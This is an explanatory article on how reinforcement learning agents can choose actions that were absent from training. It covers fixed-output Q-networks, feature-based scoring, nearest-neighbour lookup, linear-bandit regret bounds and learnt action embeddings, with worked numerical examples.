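# Generalization to previously unseen actions in reinforcement learning agents

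## Why a trained agent cannot normally use a new action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Researchers have used it to play video games, control robots and recommend products. In most of this work, the designer fixes the list of actions before training starts, and the trained agent can choose only from that list. If a robot later gets a new tool, or a shop gets a new product, the designer usually has to train the agent again. Jain, Szot and Lim (2020), in *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, called that retraining expensive and asked whether an agent could use unseen actions without it. Unseen actions are those that were in no action set the agent met during training.

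### States, actions and values

The video game Breakout is a convenient example because it has only four actions. The player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks and scores for each brick that breaks. In the version that researchers use, documented in Farama Foundation's *Breakout*, action 0 does nothing, 1 serves the ball, 2 moves the paddle right and 3 moves it left.

At each step the agent receives the state of the game (in practice an image of the screen) and picks an action. The game then moves to a new state and returns a reward, here the change in score. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. Researchers write π(a|s) for the probability the policy assigns to action a in state s.

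The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, a tuple

(S, A, T, R, γ)

where S is the set of states, A is the action set, and T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. R is the reward function. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier. Authors vary the tuple a little, some leaving out γ and others adding a distribution over starting states, but A is always in it.

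The agent's aim is a high return, the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of the rewards still to come. The value function Q(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. It obeys the Bellman equation, which defines the value of one step through the value of the next:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ], with the maximum over all a′ in A.

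The formula takes its maximum over the action set A, so the value of moving left now depends on which actions will be available a moment later. Adding a useful action to A may raise the true values of the old actions, since the agent could follow them with the new one, and removing an action may lower them. Strictly speaking, the values an agent learnt with one action set apply only to that set.

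### Four outputs and a fifth action

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to estimate Q from the screen. The network takes the last four frames and boils them down, layer by layer, to 256 numbers. Write h(s) for those numbers. The output layer then has one unit for each valid action, between 4 and 18 of them depending on the game. With four actions it computes

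Q(s, i) = wᵢ · h(s) + bᵢ, for i = 0, 1, 2, 3,

where wᵢ is a row of 256 weights and bᵢ is one further number. The agent compares the four results and, apart from some random moves for the sake of exploration, sends the command with the highest.

Suppose the console gains a fifth command that moves the paddle at double speed. The network has no fifth row, so it produces no score for the command, and the comparison never includes it. An engineer could add a fifth row, but its 257 numbers would be untrained, and random numbers would give a score unrelated to what the command does. No one can describe the command to the network either, because its only input is the screen.

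Mnih and colleagues chose to give each action its own output so that a single pass through the network scores every action. Some earlier systems had fed the action into the network together with the state, which takes a separate pass for each action under consideration. The drawback of separate outputs is that the network represents an action only by its position in the last layer.

That is also why swapping two actions does so much damage, even though there are still four actions. Suppose the ball is falling to the right of the paddle and the outputs are 0.2, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3. Output 2 is the highest, so the program sends command 2 and the paddle moves right. If the game is changed so that command 2 moves the paddle left and command 3 moves it right, the same screen produces the same four outputs. The program sends command 2 without reporting an error, and the paddle moves away from the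 ball. Training set the weights w₂ when command 2 moved the paddle right, and while the weights stay fixed, the agent will repeat the mistake every time the situation recurs.

Hoppe, Akkerman and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Grid*, measured both failures. Their agents cross a two-dimensional maze by combining pushes from several actuators that point in different directions. Reaching the target earns 10 points and each step costs 0.05. In the basic maze, their own method had a median score of 9.58 and an older method had 9.57. They then shuffled which actuator pointed where and ran the same trained networks again. Both methods dropped to −4.95, the score of an agent that never reaches the target. They could not run the test with extra network outputs because the saved networks would not load.

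The newer method was a partial exception when the actuators were numbered in compass order. It still scored 8.28 with two more actuators, but fell to −4.48 with four more. When the actuators were in random order, it failed with only two more. Its network outputs positions on a numbered scale of actuators. If neighbours on the scale point in similar directions, making the scale slightly longer presumably changes what most positions mean only a little.

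Shuffling the actions during training, so that the agent cannot rely on their order, does not necessarily solve the problem. Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* with Algorithm Distillation, a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) that reads a long history of states, actions and rewards and predicts the next action. Its success rate in a small grid world fell when the researchers reordered or replaced the actions, and training on reordered sets made it slightly worse. This is a stronger result than the maze failures because the history the model reads contains evidence that the actions have changed. Sinii and colleagues attribute the failure to the output layer, which ties each position to one meaning. Their own model, Headless-AD, omits that layer.

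### How an action set can change

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning*, sort changes by comparing the old and new action sets. The new set may contain the old one (expansion) or lie inside it (contraction). The two may also overlap without either containing the other (partial change) or share no actions (complete change). Comparing sets misses reordering, because {left, right} and {right, left} are the same set. Reordering therefore needs its own entry, as does replacement, where the number of actions stays the same but the actions themselves change.

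| Change | What happens | Example | Effect on a network with fixed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | The same actions get different numbers | The left and right buttons of a game controller trade places | It runs and sends the wrong commands |
| Replacement | New actions take over the numbers of old ones | The fire button now raises a shield | It runs and treats the new action as the old one |
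| Expansion | New actions join the old ones | A robot hand with two fingers gets two more | It never picks the new actions |
| Contraction | Some actions disappear | The robot hand loses a finger | It runs once the software blocks the missing outputs |
| Partial change | Some actions stay, some go and some are new | A news site keeps its long reads and swaps yesterday's stories for today's | The old actions work only if they keep their numbers |
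| Complete change | No old action remains | A robot gets a box of tools it has never handled | Nothing it learnt about its outputs applies |

The rows overlap, since replacing every action, for instance, is also a complete change. The number of actions still matters in practice, because if it stays the same after a replacement, the old network still runs and its errors are easy to miss. Contraction is the mildest case, and Pan and colleagues handle it by masking the outputs that no longer correspond to an action. Even with masking, the agent may head for a state whose only good exit was the removed action, because under the Bellman equation the values it learned depend on the actions that were available later.

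### Where knowledge of a new action comes from

An agent that has neither a description of two new commands nor any experience of them can only guess between them, and a better network does not help. Methods for unseen actions therefore bring in knowledge from outside the original training, either from information someone supplies beforehand or from trials the agent makes during deployment.

Jain and colleagues, whose agents choose among unfamiliar tools, take the first approach. They start with action observations, which are recordings of an action's effects collected separately from the task. For example, videos might show an unfamiliar blade being used on various objects. A separate network compresses the recordings into an action embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the action, and the policy takes this vector as an input. The policy can then choose the blade for a task that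 requires cutting without having tried it in that task.

Zero-shot use means using an unseen action in a task with no further training and no trials of it in that task. The agent needs a recording or description of every new action, and a policy that can take this information as input. The information must also show the property that the task needs. Videos of a blade lying on a table, for example, would not show that it cuts. The wider literature on zero-shot generalisation mostly left out new actions. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines the setting in much the same way, with no extra training in the test environment and no data from it. In its formal model, the rewards, the dynamics and the look of the environment can all vary between training and testing, but the action set is fixed by assumption.

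The second route needs no description. The agent sends a command, sees what happens, and takes the result into account in its next choice. In-context adaptation means that the agent improves this way during deployment by reading its history, without changing its weights. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write such a policy as π_θ(a | o, C), where o is the current observation, C is the context (typically past observations, actions and rewards), and θ is the fixed weights. According to *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the visible sign of in-context adaptation is that performance rises as relevant information builds up in the context.

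Feeding a history into a network does not guarantee this, as Algorithm Distillation's trouble with reordered actions shows. Run and Ding suggest testing for it by pairing the same observation with different histories and checking whether the agent's choice changes as the histories warrant. In the rewired Breakout, a history in which command 2 kept moving the paddle left should make the agent more likely to choose command 3. A history from before the rewiring would mislead it, so such an agent also has to discount outdated evidence.

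To adapt in context, an agent needs trials in the task itself and enough time between changes to benefit from them. *Learning-Guided Sparsification of Dynamic Graphs in Robotic Exploration* describes a case where that time was too short.

In that 2026 paper, a robot picks its next destination from a graph of its surroundings, and every move changes which destinations are available. The designers had planned to let the model learn its actions by experiment, but the available actions never stayed the same long enough. They had the model output a probability distribution over the map instead.

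In fine-tuning, the agent also tries out the new action set, but a training algorithm then adjusts its weights θ to fit the results. After an expansion, Pan and colleagues add output units with random weights, let the agent explore, and then train it on what it found. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2019), in *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set*, designed a policy whose number of parameters does not depend on the number of actions. Their agent needs no new output units and adapts quickly when actions arrive, but it still has to update its weights. Fine-tuning therefore requires a training process that keeps running after deployment. Kirk and colleagues also point out that anyone who has verified or audited the old network will probably have to do so again after each update.

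Papers use these terms differently. Sinii and colleagues call their aim zero-shot because no weights change, but Headless-AD tries out actions in the task before it uses them well, which is in-context adaptation by the definitions above.

### The interface limit and the competence limit

An interface limit or a competence limit can keep an agent from using a new command, and the safety of a fixed action set depends on which one applies. An interface limit means that the surrounding system will not carry out the command. For example, if a robot arm's controller ignores every command outside a short list, and "weld" is not on that list, the arm will not weld however much the agent improves. A competence limit means that the agent does not know how to use the command, even if the system would carry it out. If engineers added "weld" to the list, the agent would still not have learnt what welding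 does or when to do it.

Zero-shot use, in-context adaptation and fine-tuning all ease the competence limit but not the interface limit, which the designers of the surrounding system set. For example, the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* lists 18 ordinary joystick commands for the Atari console and one more for its reset switch, which most interfaces ignore.

*The Emergence of Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Lin and colleagues, 2026) separates the two limits more thoroughly. Its agent has no action list. The agent generates strings of bytes, a decoder turns each string into a number, a list or some other value, and the environment either executes the value or rejects it. A rejection leaves the state unchanged and incurs a small penalty. In a grid task that accepted only pairs of numbers, the environment rejected about 99% of the agent's attempts during training.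 The trained agents still reached the goal in 50 of 60 test episodes, using only pairs of numbers.

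## Choosing actions by their features instead of their labels

The Breakout network had no row of weights for a fifth command. A network that takes an action's features as a second input needs no such row. The features form a vector, e, which for a kitchen tool might hold its length, weight and sharpness. The network then computes one score for the state and the action together:

score(s, a) = f(h(s), e)

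Here h(s) is the network's summary of the state, as before, and f is another part of the network, which uses the same weights for every action. To score a new tool, the program runs f once more with that tool's features.

Jain and colleagues turn these scores into a choice with a softmax, a formula that converts any list of numbers into probabilities. If the available actions a₁ to aₖ have features e₁ to eₖ, then

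π(aᵢ | s, A) = exp f(h(s), eᵢ) / [exp f(h(s), e₁) + … + exp f(h(s), eₖ)].

Suppose three tools score 2, 1 and 0, and the agent picks them with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If a fourth tool with a score of 3 is added, the agent picks it with a probability of 64% without any change to the network's weights, and the other three drop to 24%, 9% and 3%, keeping their old proportions.

The order of the list does not matter, because each tool has its own features. This property is called permutation invariance, and it means that relabelling or reordering the actions leaves the agent's behaviour the same apart from the labels. It would fix the Breakout agent whose left and right commands were swapped, but only if someone updated the features. If command 2 still had the features of a move to the right, the agent would make the same mistake as before.

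Scoring by features has two drawbacks. The program has to run f once for every available action, which Mnih and colleagues avoided by using separate outputs. The formula also scores each action independently of the others. A ramp may be worth much more if there is also a ball to roll down it, but the score cannot reflect this unless the state shows the ball.

### Actions described in words

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space* (2015), He, Chen and colleagues took an action's features from its wording. They worked on text games, in which the player reads a passage and picks one of several written options. The options change from passage to passage, and there is no limit to the sentences a game might offer, so giving each possible option its own output is impractical.

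Their deep reinforcement relevance network (DRRN) uses one network for the passage and another for the option. Each takes in the words of its text, ignoring their order, and produces a vector. The score is the inner product of the two vectors, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results:

Q(s, a) = h_s · h_a

The option's vector serves the same purpose as a row of weights in the Breakout network, but the DRRN computes it from the option's words. The DRRN uses the same weights for every option, so learning from one option also changes the others' scores.

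One of the games, *Machine of Death*, has random events and up to nine options at a time. The DRRN averaged a reward of 11.2. A network that took in all the options at once, with one output for each position in the list, averaged 5.2. A network that took the passage joined with a single option as its input averaged 3.4, so taking the action as an input is not enough to play the game well. Eight people averaged −5.5 on their first attempts and 16.0 once they had experience.

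He and colleagues then had two people reword nearly all the options. About 19% of the words in the new versions were outside the network's vocabulary. The DRRN's reward fell only slightly, from 11.2 to 10.5. The other two networks' rewards also barely changed, so the DRRN is not the only network that can handle new wording. Each reworded option leads to the same place in the story as the original, so the test did not include any unseen actions.

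They came closer to testing unseen actions when they scored invented options that the game does not offer. In one scene, people look up in terror and flee. The trained network gave the real option "Look up" a score of 16.6. Among the invented options, "Stay calmly" got 2.0, "Insert a coin" −1.4 and "Yell at everyone" −13.5. The ranking looks sensible, but the game has no outcomes for the invented options to compare their scores with.

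*Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) still describes the DRRN as a prominent method for text games because it handles large and changing sets of actions.

### Looking up the nearest actions

A text game offers a handful of options, but an online shop may have millions of products, and scoring every one at each step takes too long. Dulac-Arnold, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Large Discrete Action Spaces*, proposed a design called Wolpertinger that scores only a few. It works in three steps:

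1. A network called the actor reads the state and outputs a point in the space of action features. Usually no real action has exactly those features.
2. The program finds the k real actions nearest to that point.
3. A second network, the critic, estimates Q for each of the k actions from the state and the action's features. The agent takes the one with the highest estimate.

The third step guards against bad neighbours. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues analysed a simple case in which each nearby action has a probability p of being a dud, worth c less than the value at the actor's point. The values of the other actions spread evenly from b below that value to b above it. On average, the best of the k actions then falls short of the highest possible value by

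pᵏ(c − b) + [2b / (k + 1)] · [(1 − pᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − p)].

With p = 0.3, b = 1 and c = 5, the shortfall is 2.5 for one neighbour, 0.26 for ten and 0.03 for a hundred. Most of the benefit comes from the first few neighbours.

The number of neighbours an agent needs depends on the task. When Dulac-Arnold and colleagues divided the force on a cart into a million values, one neighbour was enough, presumably because neighbouring forces do almost the same thing. On a simulated recommender system with 13,138 items, an agent that used only one neighbour failed to learn. Scoring all the items worked but made training about 15 times slower than scoring the nearest 1%.

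Adding an unseen action to Wolpertinger only requires putting its features on the lookup list, but the agent may never use it. The actor learnt where to point from the training actions, and the critic never scores an action that is far from that point. A tool with unusual features might therefore go unused even if it is the best one available. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues noted that an agent that scores actions by their features can reason about unseen ones, but they did not hold any actions back to test this, which left the question to later work on unseen tools.

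### How much a network can do without action features

An ordinary deep Q-network (DQN), with one output per action, can still generalise a little among the actions it trained on, because the outputs share all the earlier layers. Zhou, Asadi and colleagues (2022) measured this generalisation in *Characterizing the Action-Generalization Gap in Deep Q-Learning*. In three simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, they gave the agent five identical copies of each action. The DQN had no information about which actions were copies.

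For comparison, they built an "oracle" that had this information. After the agent took action a, the oracle updated the value of every action ã in proportion to its similarity to a, written K(a, ã) and running from 0 to 1:

Q(s, ã) ← Q(s, ã) + α K(a, ã) [r + γV(s′) − Q(s, ã)]

Here α sets the size of the learning step and V(s′) is the value of the next state. Zhou and colleagues define the action-generalization gap as the difference in learning performance between the oracle and the DQN.

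With five copies, the DQN took at most twice as long to learn as the oracle. Zhou and colleagues reasoned that it would have taken about five times as long with no generalisation. That estimate is a little loose, since an agent may do well once it has learnt about one good copy of each action. The DQN generalised less well as the number of actions grew. On a pendulum task, there was no gap between the DQN and the oracle with five copies, but there was a clear one with 15. With 50 copies, the DQN also ended up with a worse policy. In most of the six Atari games they tried, five copies were enough to cause a large gap. They described their evidence as preliminary.

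The oracle did worse than the DQN on two tasks where its information about action similarity was wrong. Zhou and colleagues had added actions that each picked one of the original actions at random, and they labeled all of these as similar for the oracle, even though two of them could push in opposite directions on the same step. Features can hurt performance in the same way if they place actions with different effects close together.

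All of these actions were in the training set, so the experiments test how fast an agent learns about familiar actions. For agents that do score actions by their features, Hoppe and colleagues in 2026 reduced the computation further than Wolpertinger had. Their program samples candidates from a box around the actor's point, choosing each coordinate separately, and the critic scores only those, so the program doesn't need a list of all the actions. As few as 40 candidates were enough in a task with 10³⁶ possible actions.

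No agent could try more than a tiny fraction of 10³⁶ actions in training, so this agent must often choose actions it has never tried. These actions are not strictly unseen, because they all belonged to the training action set and combined familiar coordinates. When the coordinates changed meaning, as in the maze with shuffled actuators, the agent failed.

### A feature that never varied in training

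Features help only if training showed the agent what each one does. Suppose tools have two features, reach and force, written (reach, force). Three training tools, (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), earn rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The agent fits a linear score:

score = w₁ · reach + w₂ · force

Setting w₁ = 1 matches all three rewards exactly. Any value of w₂ matches them too, because the force was always 0. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, settles the choice at w₂ = 0. (It also pulls w₁ down to 14/(14 + λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, but with a weak penalty this is almost 1.)

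The agent then encounters two new tools, with features (2.5, 0) and (4, 5). It correctly scores the first at 2.5, but it scores the second at 4 and therefore chooses it. If each unit of force actually reduces the reward by 2, the second tool's reward is 4 − 10 = −6.

The agent fitted its training data perfectly but misjudged the new tool because force never varied in training. Even one training tool with some force could have prevented the error, but any number of additional tools without force would not have. Distance from the training tools doesn't explain the error, at least while the linear formula holds, because (8, 0) is about as far from them as (4, 5) and the agent would score it correctly at 8. An agent that learns to predict harm instead of reward would be just as wrong about a tool whose harm depends on its force.

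Two features that always vary together cause a similar problem. If the training tools had been (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), the data would have determined only the sum w₁ + w₂, so the agent could not have told which feature produced the reward.

A neural network may not even learn w₂ = 0. If an input is always 0 during training, the weights attached to it get no training signal. They keep their random starting values unless weight decay shrinks them, so the score of a forceful tool may depend partly on chance.

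*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied this more generally for networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Outside the range of the training data, these networks' predictions soon follow straight lines. The networks can therefore extrapolate a linear relationship, but Xu and colleagues proved this only for very wide two-layer networks whose training data cover every direction. In their experiments, errors were much larger when one input stayed constant during training. Straight-line extrapolation also fails if the true relationship bends, for example if extra reach stops helping beyond a certain length. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) cautions that the theorem does not automatically extend to the smoother units in many current networks.

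### Guarantees for linear rewards

Bandit theory can measure how little a learner knows about a direction in feature space. A bandit problem is a reinforcement-learning problem in which each action earns a reward and has no later consequences. In a linear contextual bandit, the learner chooses from a list of actions that may change each round. Each action has a feature vector x, and its expected reward is x · θ, where θ is an unknown vector of weights. In the tool example, θ is (1, −2).

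Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, applied this to the front page of Yahoo, where editors kept adding and removing articles. Their algorithm, LinUCB, chooses the action with the highest value of

x · θ̂ + α √(xᵀV⁻¹x).

The first term is the estimated reward, where θ̂ is the current estimate of θ. The second is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix V adds up the features of past choices, making the bonus large when x points in a direction the learner has rarely tried. The parameter α sets the bonus's weight.

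After the three training tools, with α and λ both set to 1, the formula gives (2.5, 0) an estimated reward of 2.33 and a bonus of 0.65, and gives (4, 5) an estimate of 3.73 and a bonus of 5.11. The larger bonus correctly marks the second tool as unfamiliar, but LinUCB adds the bonus to the estimate, so the learner picks (4, 5) and earns −6. It then updates its weights to about 0.84 for reach and −1.80 for force, close to the true values, and picks (2.5, 0) in the next round. The agent with fixed weights would keep choosing (4, 5).

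Subtracting the bonus instead of adding it would have steered the learner to (2.5, 0) from the start, but it would also have kept the learner away from a forceful tool that was good.

The theory limits the learner's regret, which is the total reward it loses compared with choosing the best available action every time. With d features and T rounds, the regret grows no faster than about

d √T log T,

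ignoring constants. The number of actions does not appear. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, proved a bound of this order for a fixed action set. Li and Chen (2019), in *Tight Regret Bounds for Infinite-armed Linear Contextual Bandits*, proved a slightly smaller one for action sets that change and may be infinite. The reason is that every trial gives information about a direction in feature space, and d features have only d independent directions. A new action is a new mixture of them.

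The number of actions does matter a little when the list is short. Jin (2026), in *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linear Contextual Bandits with Arbitrary Adaptive Action Sets*, considered an opponent who chooses each list after seeing everything the learner has done, and uses the directions in which the learner is still unsure. With K actions per round, where K is between 2 and d, the regret can be kept to about K^(1/4) √(dT), ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 features and 16 actions, this is 20√T, compared with 100√T from the older bound. As the lists get longer, Jin's bound rises until it meets the older one. The algorithms that achieve Jin's bound are too slow to be practical because they go through a huge number of possible corrections to the learner's estimate.

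These guarantees require the expected reward to be linear in the features, with the same weights in every round. The features and weights must be bounded, and the noise in the rewards must average zero and rarely be extreme. The learner must also see the features of every available action and keep learning from the rewards it receives. A zero-shot agent does not keep learning, so the regret bound does not apply to it. Even for an agent that does, the bound limits only the total loss, so the first trial of an action can still be disastrous, as with the tool that earned −6.

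Features help a learner judge a new action only if it shares what it learns about those features across actions. In one version of LinUCB, each article has its own weights, so a new article's weights all start at zero, regardless of what the learner has learned about other articles. Li and colleagues also built a version in which all articles share some weights, so the learner can apply what it learned from earlier articles to new ones. On records of more than 33 million visits, their method got 12.5% more clicks than a standard algorithm that ignored the features.

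### Guarantees for gradual changes

Most reinforcement-learning tasks are not linear and last more than one step. A weaker assumption is that actions with similar features have similar values:

|Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)| ≤ L · ‖e′ − e‖

The right-hand side is L times the distance between the two feature vectors, where L, the Lipschitz constant, is the fastest rate at which the value can change. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) shows that the bound holds if the value of every state is bounded and the rewards and transition probabilities change gradually with the action.

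To see where L comes from, suppose that moving one unit in feature space changes the immediate reward by at most Lᵣ. Suppose it also changes the transition probabilities, added up over all next states, by at most Lₚ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no state is worth more than 1/(1 − γ), so the bound holds with

L = Lᵣ + γLₚ / (1 − γ).

With Lᵣ = 1 and Lₚ = 0.1, L is 1.9 when γ is 0.9 and 10.9 when γ is 0.99. The guarantee therefore gets weaker as the agent looks further ahead, because a small difference in where an action leads can have a large effect on later rewards.

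Sometimes no finite Lipschitz constant L exists. A 2.0-metre pole can press a switch two metres away, but a 1.99-metre pole cannot, however similar their features are. *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces* (2021) notes that a function with such a jump has an infinite Lipschitz constant.

*Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* assumes that an action's effects change gradually with its features, and uses this to bound how much reward an agent must lose because some possible actions are unavailable. The bound depends on the largest distance between any possible action and its nearest available substitute. It applies to the best policy for the available actions, which the agent may not have found. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) makes the same assumption about new actions, and warns that without some such structure there is little hope of using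 past experience when they arrive.

The bound also applies to true values, but an agent has only a network's estimates of them. If the estimates change at a rate of at most M, the error on a new action can exceed the error on a familiar one by as much as (L + M) times the distance between them. A small training error therefore indicates accurate estimates only for new actions close to familiar ones.

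In the tool example, which lasts a single step, the true reward changes by at most √5 ≈ 2.24 per unit of distance. The tool (2.5, 0) is half a unit from (3, 0), which earned 3, so its reward must lie between 1.9 and 4.1. The tool (4, 5) is 5.1 units from (3, 0), so its reward could lie anywhere between −8.4 and 14.4. That range includes the true value of −6 but is too wide to help the agent choose. The agent also would not know the 2.24 limit. Among its training tools, the reward never changed by more than 1 per unit, and using L = 1 would put the lowest possible reward for (4, 5) at −2.1, which is above the true value.

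## Learning action embeddings from what actions do

A network that scores actions by their features can handle new actions, but someone has to supply the features. *Learning Action Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2019) has the agent learn them from what each action does. Actions that change the state in similar ways get similar embeddings, so what the agent learns about one action also applies to its neighbours. The method was designed for large action sets, but several methods for new actions build on it.

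### A policy in two parts

The internal policy, πᵢ, reads the state s and picks a point e in the space of action embeddings. The choice is partly random, because the internal policy draws the point from a normal distribution whose centre depends on the state. A decoder, f, then turns the point into an action by finding the action with the most similar embedding:

e ~ πᵢ(· | s), a = f(e).

Many points lead to the same action. The overall policy, πₒ, therefore gives an action the total probability of all the points that the decoder maps to it:

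πₒ(a | s) = ∫ πᵢ(e | s) de, over all e with f(e) = a.

Suppose a robot on a straight track can move left, stay or move right, and these actions have the embeddings −1, 0 and 1. The decoder maps points below −0.5 to moving left, points above 0.5 to moving right, and the rest to staying. If the internal policy's distribution is centred at 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the robot has a 58% chance of moving right, a 41% chance of staying and a 1% chance of moving left.

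This resembles Wolpertinger with a single neighbour and no critic to check the choice. The main difference is that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues took the embeddings as given.

### Training the decoder to identify actions

To learn the embeddings, Chandak and colleagues add a network g that takes the states before and after a move, s and s′, and outputs a point in embedding space. The decoder must identify the agent's action from this point alone. If the robot moved from position 3 to position 4, the decoder should output "right". Researchers call this inverse dynamics because the usual (forward) problem is to predict the next state from the action.

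The loss is

L = −E[ ln P̂(a | s, s′) ],

where P̂ is the probability that g and the decoder together assign to the action the agent really took. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. In the simplest version,

P̂(a | s, s′) = exp(wₐ · g(s, s′)) / Σ exp(w_b · g(s, s′)), with the sum over all actions b.

The decoder stores an embedding vector wₐ for each action a. Training moves wₐ towards the points that g outputs when the agent takes action a, so actions with similar effects end up with nearby embeddings. After training, the agent no longer needs g.

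Chandak and colleagues found that squared distance worked better than the inner product as a measure of similarity. They give no reason, but with the inner product, an embedding that lies in the middle of the others can never score highest for any point, so the agent would never choose that action. With squared distance, every action with a distinct embedding is nearest to some points.

The loss does not involve the reward, so every move is a training example, even in a task where rewards are rare. But the embeddings may not separate actions that have the same effect on the state but different rewards. Suppose two buttons both move the robot right, one burns more fuel, and the state does not include the fuel level. The decoder can do no better than give each button a probability of 50%, and nothing in the loss pushes their embeddings apart. The internal policy may then be unable to choose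 reliably the one that burns less fuel. The same would apply to a button that did harm the state does not show.

Chandak and colleagues proved that, for any fixed decoder of this kind, the gradient of the overall policy's expected return equals the gradient obtained by treating the point e as the action. Any standard policy-gradient algorithm for continuous actions can therefore train the internal policy, without computing the integral or working out which points belong to which action.

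The whole algorithm, PG-RA (policy gradients with representations for actions), runs as follows:

1. The agent acts at random for a number of episodes, and the program trains g and the decoder on the recorded moves.
2. At each later step, the internal policy picks a point, the decoder turns it into an action, and the agent takes the action.
3. The program updates the internal policy from the reward.
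4. The program can also keep updating g and the decoder from each new move, or leave them as they are.

### What the theorems guarantee

The theory rests on two assumptions. One is that the embedding captures everything the two states reveal about the action, so that s and s′ give no further clue once e is known:

P(a | s, s′) = ∫ P(a | e) P(e | s, s′) de.

The other is that each point in embedding space belongs to exactly one action, so P(a | e) is 1 for that action and 0 for the rest.

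Under these assumptions, Chandak and colleagues proved that some combination of a decoder and an internal policy performs as well as the best possible policy. The theorem concerns what the two-part design can represent, and does not guarantee that training will find the right combination or that a learnt decoder will satisfy the assumptions. If the decoder never outputs a certain action, no internal policy can make the agent take it, however valuable the action is.

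Under a second theorem, the internal policy's weights converge during training, with probability one, to a point where the gradient of the expected return is zero (or would only push the weights out of their allowed range). That point may be a local optimum well below the best policy. For this to hold, the critic has to learn fastest, the decoder more slowly and the internal policy slowest. The proof also relies on results for linear networks, but the experiments used nonlinear ones. Both theorems assume a fixed, finite action set.

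### Results with thousands of actions

Chandak and colleagues first tested PG-RA in a maze like the one Hoppe and colleagues used. The agent can switch each of n actuators on or off, which gives 2ⁿ actions, and they ran the maze with 16, 256 and 4,096 actions. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 100, every step carries a small penalty, and an episode lasts at most 150 steps. A standard actor-critic agent did worse as the number of actions grew, although the goal stayed the same. The agent with learnt embeddings did well at all three sizes.

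In the maze, the program learnt two-dimensional embeddings from 2,000 random episodes and then kept them fixed. The embeddings formed a recognisable map of the agent's movements. Combinations of opposing actuators, which barely move the agent, were in the middle, and combinations that push hard in one direction were at the edges.

The other two tests were recommender systems, one with 1,498 video tutorials and one with 1,843 tools in a media editor. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* lists both among the systems Adobe Research was building. The agents interacted with simulated users, which the researchers modelled on 29 million recorded clicks for the tutorials and 1.75 billion for the tools. Only 5% of the items gave any reward. PG-RA learned its first embeddings from 10,000 random episodes, then achieved up to twice the return of the standard methods on tutorials and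 up to three times their return on tools. The standard agents mostly ended up choosing items with a high immediate reward.

These gains in learning speed and final return are large, but they involve only familiar actions, because every tutorial and tool was in the action set from the first episode.

### Embeddings from the company actions keep

In *The Natural Language of Actions*, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2019) learned action embeddings from demonstrations instead. Their method, Act2Vec, adapts word2vec, which gives words similar vectors if they tend to appear near the same other words. Act2Vec treats a sequence of actions like a sentence. An action's context is whatever comes just before and after it, and in their experiments this included only the neighbouring actions.

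Each action has a vector a and each context has a vector c. The model estimates the probability that a pair comes from a real demonstration as σ(a · c) = 1/(1 + exp(−a · c)). For every real pair, training increases

ln σ(a · c) + k E[ ln σ(−a · c′) ],

where c′ is a context drawn at random and k is the number of random contexts per real one. Real pairs get larger inner products and random pairs smaller ones, so actions with similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

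In one experiment, Tennenholtz and Mannor recorded 3,000 actions of a person walking through a two-dimensional maze. They used embeddings learned from these actions in a three-dimensional game where an agent collects good apples and avoids bad ones. The agent scored actions with an inner product, much like the text-game network of He and colleagues. The total reward rose by 20% when each action was a sequence of two moves instead of one. Sequences of three moves helped only when the agent explored by first picking a cluster of similar sequences and then a sequence within it.

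In another experiment, an agent learnt to draw squares from a reward given only at the end of the drawing. It represented its past strokes as the sum of their embeddings, which came from 70,000 human drawings. It did better than agents that used random embeddings or plain labels.

The largest set of demonstrations was over a million replays of the strategy game StarCraft II, with more than two billion actions. The researchers only plotted the resulting embeddings and did not train an agent with them. One cluster contained the commands for training Marines, which are infantry, and Medivacs, which carry and heal them. The two units do different things, but players build them together. Training an inverse-dynamics decoder would not push these commands close together, because their effects are easy to distinguish. Act2Vec embeddings therefore suit an agent that should act as experts do, but are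 less reliable for finding a substitute for a missing action.

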